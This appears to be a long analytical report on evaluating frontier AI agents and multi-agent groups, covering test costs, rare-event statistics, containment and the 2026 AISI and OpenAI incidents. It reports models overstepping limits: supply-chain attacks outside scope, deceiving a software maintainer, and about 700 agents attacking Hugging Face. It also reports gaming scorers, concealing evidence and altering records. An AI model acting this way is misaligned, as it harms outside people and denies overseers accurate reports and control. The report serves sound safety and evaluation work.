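| One year | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |

If the best models' horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 13% in three weeks and almost triples in six months. Tests that are six months out of date therefore seem a bigger problem than results that take three weeks to produce. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows by 18% in three weeks and to 4.1 times its original length in six months. Growth over six months is also larger with a doubling time of seven months, because six months contains almost nine times as many doublings as three weeks, however long a doubling takes.

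But the formula measures only how much the best models improve during a delay, not what testers miss when they have to hurry. A one-week test might miss a dangerous capability altogether, and the factor of 1.04 would not reflect that. A doubled horizon also does not mean that a model is twice as dangerous.

The two problems also make each other worse. Testers who can't build new tests in three weeks have to use the ones they already have. Three more weeks will add little if those tests are too easy, but if suitable tests are ready, testers could use the time to try better prompts and tools, repeat runs and read transcripts. Longer access therefore helps most when testers started building their tests months before they received the model.

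### The missing trend for groups of agents

METR and AISI mainly measure single agents. As Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, METR has acknowledged that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, and that working or competing with others would probably make tasks harder. Extra agents help greatly on some tasks and do harm on others, so there is no fixed way to convert a single agent's time horizon into a group's.

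OpenAI has occasionally compared a model working alone with the same model working with other agents. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 when it delegated parts of the work to other agents, according to R&D World. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0. Adding agents raised the score more than upgrading the model did, at least on this benchmark, where scores were already near the top. But a comparison from a single point in time isn't enough to measure how quickly groups of agents are improving.

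To learn whether groups of agents improve faster or slower than single agents, someone would have to give the same tasks to groups of the same size, in the same harness, with successive generations of models. METR's and AISI's figures don't come from tests like this, so they can't be used to compare the two rates.

If coordination doubles the length of task a model can complete, a user with a group of agents has what a single agent will offer one doubling time later. With a doubling time of four months, that lead is longer than any of the access windows described above. If harnesses also improved, so that the gain from coordination itself doubled every year, a group's horizon would double every three months instead of every four. But better models could also shrink a group's advantage on tasks they have mastered, since Kim and colleagues found that teams add less where a single agent already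 does well. Testers can't tell from single-agent trends which of these will happen.

A group of AI agents can also become more capable without a new model. Developers sometimes change how copies of a model coordinate in a product without giving outsiders early access to reassess the risks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testers who examine a system only when the underlying model changes will miss these changes in coordination.

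### Models at work before release

A developer can use a new model for its own software and research before any customer has access. During that time, the model could damage the company's systems or those of others, and it could help build its successor. A test completed the day before public release is too late to prevent any of this.

OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026, when its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. It then tightened its controls on training and testing, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, it added alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and required the model to pass them before internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company restricted the model's use at first, then made it more widely available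 to staff as a coding agent. Failing the alignment tests could therefore block internal use, but OpenAI ran those tests itself.

Outside testers usually have little role at this stage. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most have worked with versions of a model that the developer provides through a remote connection, not with the systems its staff use. Suppose a company uses a model internally for ten weeks before releasing it and gives outsiders access for the last three. The testers might finish in time for the public release, but the company would already have been using the model for seven weeks when they started.

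Giving evaluators earlier access to the model alone would leave some questions open. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, but worried that if later models showed fewer such problems, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

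### Slower progress in ordinary work

Some evidence suggests testers have more time than the doubling times imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Naam argues that ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks, which have to be easy to score.

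METR's November update also reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid gains have come mainly in coding and mathematics, where developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check.

This is good evidence that not everything improves at the same rate. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because it is usually easy to check whether an attack has worked. OpenAI's figures also cover only four months at one company, where staff choose which tasks to give the models. If staff hand over harder work as the models improve, progress will look slower than it is.

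Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group, so its human times may be wrong. That would not necessarily affect the doubling time. If the people METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. If they were especially slow on the longest tasks, though, the estimated doubling time would be too short. AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, so it can't rule out this kind of error in its own figures.

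Public use may also spread slowly enough for tests after release to help. A bank that needs a year to connect agents to its payment systems can act on a test published six months after the model's release. A late result can still prevent most of the harm from a risk that grows as more customers adopt a model, but not when one user could cause serious damage on the first day.

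## How to test a system of many agents, and what a test costs

Government evaluators now test agents on work that would take a person many hours, but their published results usually cover one agent working alone. To test a group, they would have to choose how many agents to run, how to connect them and how to score what they produce together. They would also need many more runs, because a group may do something dangerous only rarely.

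### What AISI tests now

AISI's best-known test of a long task is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

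Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts would still produce three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. GPT-5.5's score also changed, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in the later report.

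The results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). However, a setup error gave both Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

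These tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of what a model does when nobody has asked for an attack. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security task with a limited scope in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one against simulated software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

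The test's automated replies probably affected the rate. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and was told to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A clear refusal might have stopped some of those attacks, although the model still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out the scope.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected the newer model to stay within its limits.

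AISI found this problem before the public could use GPT-6 Astra, but published the finding on 28 September, after the release. OpenAI said AISI had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the results came out two weeks after the public release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI tested both models with safeguards off, so neither result shows how often the public version would cause harm.

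None of these results shows how a group of agents would perform. AISI describes its simulated networks as a challenge for "an AI agent", and it compares scores between models, not between one agent and a team. The published account of the September simulation also describes a single model working in each run.

### What a group test has to vary

A model's score already depends on much besides the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompts, the settings and the software environment as part of what an agent test measures. A group adds several more choices, and at least five of them can change the result:

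- **Number of agents.** Testers need several sizes, because the gain from another agent may shrink, disappear or turn into a loss.
- **Harness.** In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, teams with a shared message store did well on a task where debating teams failed.
- **Communication.** Testers can run the same group with messages on and off. If agents break their limits equally often either way, the cause probably lies in the model. If they do it only when they can talk, a test of one agent would miss it.
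- **Mix of models.** Customers may combine agents from several companies, and a cautious agent may act differently when a less cautious one gives it instructions.
- **Time and computing power.** A group with a fixed deadline may use a thousand times as many tokens as one agent, while a group with a fixed budget has to divide the tokens up.

Computing power affects test results enough to distort comparisons over time. AISI found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability, the difficulty of tasks it could solve and the apparent speed of progress across models. Testers should therefore report the limits for both each agent and the whole team when they test a group.

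Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five team sizes, three harnesses, two communication settings, three mixes of models and two time limits make 180 combinations. Testers could instead start from one standard setup and change one thing at a time, which takes only 11 combinations. But this can give the wrong answer when the effect of one choice depends on another. If Qi and colleagues had used debate as their standard setup, they would have concluded that larger teams barely help. A tester with a limited budget should probably try every harness with at least one small and one large team, and vary the rest one at a time.

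The September simulation also suggests varying the replies to a model's requests for permission, which have no equivalent in an ordinary question set. The simulation automated those replies, but in a group they might come from a coordinating agent trying to finish the task. Testers would need to try coordinators that approve, refuse and give vague answers, since the reply could easily matter more than the number of agents.

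### Getting the most out of a team

Elicitation is harder with a team because testers must get good work from each agent and then use that work well. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied the second step separately in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. They had a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, attempt each question eight times independently, then compared ways to turn the eight results into one answer.

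On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, a single run was right 27% of the time. Taking the most common answer from eight runs raised this to 33%. The researchers also gave the results of the eight runs to another agent, which could compare the final answers, search the transcripts and read the passages it needed. This raised the score to 56%, close to the share of questions (about 59%) on which at least one of the eight runs was right.

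A tester who used the vote would have concluded that eight agents were only slightly better than one. The eight runs were the same in both cases, and the extra agent added 5.7% to their cost.

A method that works on one task may fail on another. Lee and colleagues had the model summarise each run and then combined the summaries. This method scored 55% on BrowseComp, close to the best method's score. On difficult medical questions it scored 7.4, below the 8.7 of a single run, while the agent that could read the transcripts scored 28.0. Testers who reuse a harness from an earlier test therefore risk understating what the team can do.

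Testers also can't assume that a result with a cheap model will hold for a frontier model. On BrowseComp, the same method was best for all three models tested, but its lead over voting was 23 percentage points for GLM-4.7-Flash, 15 for a larger model and 11 for the largest. Lee and colleagues used only 150 questions because long runs are expensive, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but a gap of 23 points is too large for that.

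Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thought a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could each have improved performance on Zero Energy. A team of agents is one kind of better harness. On tasks that a single agent always completes, a team can only save time or money, so testers would learn more from tasks that a single agent usually fails.

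Too much tuning causes the opposite error, because the score then partly measures how well the harness fits the test tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends splitting the tasks. Testers explore with two to five of them, tune on another 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares are only a starting point, but they are hard to apply to group tests, which tend to use a few long tasks. With five tasks, the final score would come from only one. To keep five for the final score, testers would need roughly 17 to 25 tasks in total.

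### Behaviour that small tests miss

If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting some dangerous behaviour during a run, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* agents starts it is $1 - 0.999^n$. This is about 2% for 20 agents and about 70% for 1,200. A tester who runs one trial with 20 agents will therefore almost certainly miss the behaviour, while a customer who runs 1,200 will probably see it on the first run.

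The 1 in 1,000 figure is an example, but measured rates for some kinds of misbehaviour are close to it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a test with 20 such tasks would have about a 1% chance of producing even one flag.

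If nothing happens in *n* independent trials, testers can still say how common the behaviour might be. They look for the highest probability *p* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty clean trials are compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%, and testers need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. The rule also helps interpret AISI's result of zero for GPT-5.5. The other two models' rates are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, that model's true rate could still have been about 6%, close to the measured rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

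If agents act independently, a tester learns as much from 150 trials of 20 agents each as from one trial of 3,000. This is no longer true when an agent's behaviour depends on what the others do. Suppose an agent that starts a behaviour gives up unless at least two others in its group start it too. In a group of 1,200, the chance that three or more start is about 12%. In a group of 20, it is about one in 900,000. Even if the tester runs 60 separate groups of 20, which is also 1,200 agents, the chance that any group reaches three is only about one in 15,000. No affordable number of small trials would find this behaviour, and the tester would have no sign of having missed it.

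Real agents could influence each other in more complicated ways. One agent's message might persuade others, or a growing number of examples on a shared board might make the behaviour look normal. Large groups could also suppress the behaviour if more agents are around to object. The calculation shows only that testers can't determine how a large group will behave by adding up results from small groups.

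Agents that share messages also don't count as separate trials for the rule of three. If one message can influence the whole group, 1,200 agents in one run provide much less evidence than 1,200 agents in separate runs. Testers who want a cautious estimate should count each group run as one trial. Ten clean runs with 1,200 agents each then leave open the possibility that the behaviour appears in about a quarter of such runs. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it overstates the limit slightly when there are so few trials.)

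### How scoring changes the result

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differed only in how METR scored cheating. To see why scoring matters so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers discard the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon would be shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule, equal to it under the second and longer under the third.

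Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Testers who count cheating as failure assume that the model couldn't have finished honestly, which gives a low estimate. Counting it as success means assuming that the model always could have. If testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, they assume that the model cheats equally on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts skew toward easy tasks and the estimate comes out too high. Testers who publish all three numbers at least let readers see how much the estimate depends on the rule.

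The problem gets worse in a team. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of cheating, 99% of single-agent runs are clean, but only 72% of runs with 32 agents and 28% of runs with 128 are. With 1,024 agents, practically every run contains some cheating, so testers who discard every affected run would have almost nothing left to score. If they keep the runs, they need to find out whether the team's result depended on the cheating. Other agents may have unknowingly built on a false result in a shared message store, so testers would have to trace each important claim back to the agent that made it.

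AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, and using a language model to scan transcripts for cheating. It also recommends checking a sample of the model's judgements against human ones. For a team of agents, a fair sample would have to include messages and shared files as well as individual transcripts.

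### When a model recognises a test

A test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its September simulation. The 29.2% figure is hard to interpret because a model that suspects a test might behave well to pass, or might attack freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but it couldn't estimate how often.

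Agents can also work out where they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Transcripts help only when a model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI (2026) measured how often GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in its written chain of thought, and separately flagged cases where acting on that reasoning undermined the meaning of the result. Neither measure can detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and NAAIMES warns that a transcript without suspicions doesn't show that the model had none.

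An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can tell the rest of its group, which could change how they all behave. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of noticing, there is about a 72% chance that at least one agent in a group of 128 will. A large group will also explore more of the simulation and find more of its gaps. Testers could run the same group in more and less realistic versions of the environment and compare how it behaves. If the group behaves the same way in both, testers can be somewhat more confident in the result, although the agents may have recognised both as simulations.

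### What a test costs

The cost of a group test rises with the number of tasks, the length of each task, the number of repeats and the number of agents. Take five tasks of six hours each, similar to the ones Zhan and colleagues used for Agensh, and repeat each one ten times. A single agent needs 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 agent-hours. Testing teams of 1, 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 agents takes 300 hours for every agent in every team:

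$$300 \times (1 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 1{,}024) = 357{,}900 \text{ agent-hours}$$

AISI's runs on Zero Energy give a way to turn this into money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, or $10.90 an hour. GPT-6 Astra took longer, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, but its hourly cost was almost the same, about $10.10. At the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, the example costs:

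| Agents in the team | Agent-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $3,300 |
| 8 | 2,400 | $26,000 |
| 32 | 9,600 | $105,000 |
| 128 | 38,400 | $419,000 |
| 1,024 | 307,200 | $3.35 million |
| All five sizes | 357,900 | $3.9 million |

The largest team accounts for 86% of the total. The estimate is rough because agents in a team may wait for each other or use more tokens to read messages, and software tasks may use tokens at a different rate from cyberattacks. It also covers only the model's computation, not staff, computers for the simulated environment or the months needed to build it.

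Using three harnesses instead of one would raise the cost to nearly $12 million. Tuning would add more, since one pass over 15 practice tasks with 1,024 agents costs about $1 million. Even an independent evaluator that could pay for all this might not have enough time. If testers can run 1,024 agents at once, the example takes at least 15 days of continuous running. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the model's release. If the developer allows only 128 agents at once, the largest team can't run.

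### Cheaper designs

Testers can save a lot by repeating the largest runs less often. In the example, running each task once instead of ten times with the team of 1,024 cuts the total cost from $3.9 million to about $890,000. Five large runs are enough to notice a big change in performance, but they reveal little about rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in none of the five, it could still occur in up to 45% of such runs.

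Testers can also stop once the result is clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This works well for success rates. But a test that stops once the average settles would usually end long before a 1-in-1,000 event appeared, so testers need a separate minimum number of runs for rare behaviour.

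Starting with small tests can avoid some expensive ones. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to decide first which results would change someone's decision, then use light tests to see whether a closer look is worthwhile. This approach suits capabilities that improve gradually. But a small test would miss behaviour that only a large group of agents produces, and would wrongly suggest that no closer look is needed.

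When agents work independently, testers can reuse the same runs to estimate results for different numbers of agents. Lee and colleagues sampled from eight runs per question to estimate the results for one, two, four and eight agents, so they needed eight runs per question instead of fifteen. The method fails once agents exchange messages, because an agent in a team of eight would have acted differently in a team of two.

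Testing only small teams and extrapolating to large ones would save the most. Results from Zhan and colleagues and from Qi and colleagues show how well this would have worked. The forecasts below assume that each doubling of team size adds as many percentage points as it did in smaller teams.

| Task | Results used for the forecast | Forecast | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting pandoc | 34% with 1 agent, 51% with 128 | 58% with 1,024 | 55% |
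| Mathematical proof | 24% with 1 agent, 42% with 4 | 69% with 32 | Levelled off below 60% |
| Finding contradictions | 4% with 1 agent, 10% with 4 | 25% with 128 | 51% |

The pandoc forecast is accurate enough for most purposes, but it started from a team of 128 agents. The other two forecasts started from four agents, and one was too high and the other too low. A different assumption would not reliably help. Assuming that each doubling multiplied the score on contradictions by the same factor as before would have given a forecast of over 90%, which is further from the measured 51% than the original forecast of 25%.

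Testers would learn little about rare behaviour or coordination failures from even an accurate forecast of average performance. A harness may work for 32 agents and break down at 1,000 because nobody can keep up with the messages. Testers could use small teams of agents to choose the harness and settings, and keep enough money for at least a few runs at the size they expect customers to use. They would still have to guess how anything larger would behave.

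### What official guidance covers

Governments have started to agree on how to run tests, but mainly for simpler tests than these. The members of the network behind the NAAIMES guide are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of them held a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, according to AISI. A year later, the network published its first guide, which covers automatically graded question sets. The guide leaves out agent tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as AISI's September simulation.

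NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Some carry over to groups of agents with little change. Testers should run a small trial before the full test to catch faults cheaply, repeat each item several times, and record the model version, settings and full logs. NAAIMES also advises them to check early results against other published scores, since a fault in how a provider runs the model can lower its performance without obvious signs. One such fault could affect every agent in a group.

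The guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and what evaluators should prioritize when they can't afford everything. Evaluators testing 1,024 agents would have to settle both questions early. The network planned to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has meanwhile written about testing whole systems, and recommends using realistic environments and measuring both the result and how the system reached it.

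A small British project tests part of the problem by examining how an agent behaves when others help it or try to mislead it. The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund is backing a pilot by the company Conscium to assess agents for specific government jobs, such as helping an intelligence analyst prepare a briefing. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes tests in which computer-controlled characters play colleagues and adversaries, and a separate AI model scores the agent's conversations with them. Some tests include questions that can't be answered from the evidence, to see whether the agent admits this or guesses.

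Departments can repeat the tests after a change to the model or its instructions, and the pilot will examine whether monitoring can detect changes once an agent is in use. That would help with updates made after a pre-release test. But a tester chooses the roles that Conscium's characters play, and the score covers only one agent. If a department later connects 50 agents that each passed, it will still need to test them together.

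## Keeping test agents contained and reconstructing what they did

Agents under test can harm people outside the test and influence one another in ways the testers did not plan. Both happened at AISI and at OpenAI in July 2026, and investigators then had to work out what the agents had done from records too long for anyone to read in full.

### Realism and containment

Containment means the technical limits that keep agents from affecting anything outside the test. Testers usually run each agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. Without a sandbox, an agent that can run any code could put important systems at risk, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The risk is greatest in tests of dangerous capabilities, because testers tell the agent to attack something and often switch off the safeguards that would normally stop it.

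But containment also makes a test less realistic. A human attacker can look things up online and download tools. An agent without internet access might fail only because it lacks a common tool, and the testers would underestimate it. If the testers connect it to the internet, it can reach people who never agreed to take part. A simulated internet avoids some of these problems, but it takes time to build, and the agent may notice that it isn't real.

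Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment supplied by Irregular left them connected. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, the oldest model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to stop when it leaves the test environment.

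### AISI's incident

To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, AISI ran a cyber task 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

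Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The overall rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) therefore doesn't describe any of the models well.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. But agents also broke their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

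The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour, but nobody had been watching the agents during the preceding days. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that the other incidents disclosed that summer also took at least several days to detect, and in some cases weeks or months. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in an NCSC statement that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

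### Nine weeks without the riskiest tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the affected evaluations on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, 65 days later, it announced that it could resume most evaluation work.

AISI had promised to make three changes before resuming the highest-risk tests, and said in October that it had made them. It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. It introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. It also reassessed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. This includes checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

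Britain's government testers went without their riskiest cyber tests for 65 days, almost three times as long as the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and that model's release. If models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by 37% in 65 days. With METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, they grow by 66%.

AISI continued some testing during the pause. Kelly reported that its director told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release in September. The supply-chain simulation AISI published on 28 September had no real targets, so it could study the same kind of behaviour with less risk to outsiders. AISI also missed fewer tests than the length of the pause suggests, because at least one model released in those weeks, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, was not available to it anyway.

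Several AISI teams worked on the security changes and had less time to build new tests. AISI also searched its older records for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported on the incident. The October announcement covered most, but not all, of AISI's evaluation work, so the pause may have lasted longer for some tests.

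Anthropic also lost testing time. The Indian Express reports that after Anthropic's models reached real organisations during external cyber evaluations, the company halted those evaluations while it added safeguards. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in an environment run by Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. When several developers rely on the same evaluator, one such fault can interrupt testing at all of them.

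### Runs that influence one another

During AISI's exercise, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so those agents did not start from the same position as the first. Resetting the sandbox between runs would not have solved this, because the material was outside the sandbox.

The 122 runs therefore can't all count as independent trials. Suppose the results of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. If each result has variance σ², the average of *n* results has a variance of

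$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent runs would have only the first part, σ²/*n*. The number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As an illustration, assume that *r* is 0.05 for AISI's exercise. The 122 runs are then worth 122/7.05, or about 17 independent ones. The value of 0.05 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

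| Assumed correlation *r* | Effective runs out of 122 | Effective runs out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Extra runs soon add little because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.05 the limit is 20, so a tester who did ten times as many runs as AISI would gain the equivalent of only about 2.4 independent runs.

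The overall rate of 8% also becomes much less certain. If the 122 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. With 17 effective runs, it is about 2% to 30%.

The formula treats every pair of runs alike. In AISI's exercise, earlier agents influenced later ones, but probably not all of them, so the real loss of information could be smaller. But if the material made later agents more likely to break their limits, 8% is too high an estimate for agents that start without it, and a wider interval does not correct that. Testers would have to repeat the task in a clean environment to find that rate.

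### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved many more agents. On 8 July, the company started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cyber tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents coordinated outside permitted channels, and some altered small parts of their own records.

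As at AISI, impossible tasks played a part. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't solve about 30% to 40% of the tasks in the intended way. The first agents to look for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to find the answers.

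Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The 90% figure applies only to agents already in contact with the group. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% ever made contact. A tester who ran a few of these agents separately might have seen some try to cheat, but could not have seen them organise an attack together.

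One agent played a large part in organising the others. While active, it sent about 10% of all work assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A reviewer who read the transcript of one of those nine agents might see it carrying out a request and miss where the request came from. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they accepted such requests.

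Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. The comparison with a single agent is a judgement from the records, since nobody gave one the same opportunity. If it is right, testers can't assume that measures that contain one agent will also contain a thousand.

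Better sandboxes may not be enough either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable within six months (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She wants developers to prevent models from having a tendency to cheat, and she wants the same rules to apply to every company.

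OpenAI has also stopped relying on sandboxes alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to get out of the test environment or contact agents that should be isolated from them. This tests containment against a group, but it can only show that containment holds against the models OpenAI already has, and the next model may find a weakness they missed.

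### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They investigated a period and a set of questions agreed with OpenAI, and interviewed nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

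On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. Transcripts selected this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but they are a poor guide to what share of agents joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main channel, whether or not they had attacked anything, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Some of these were also in the first set, and the investigators reviewed about 1,300 in total.

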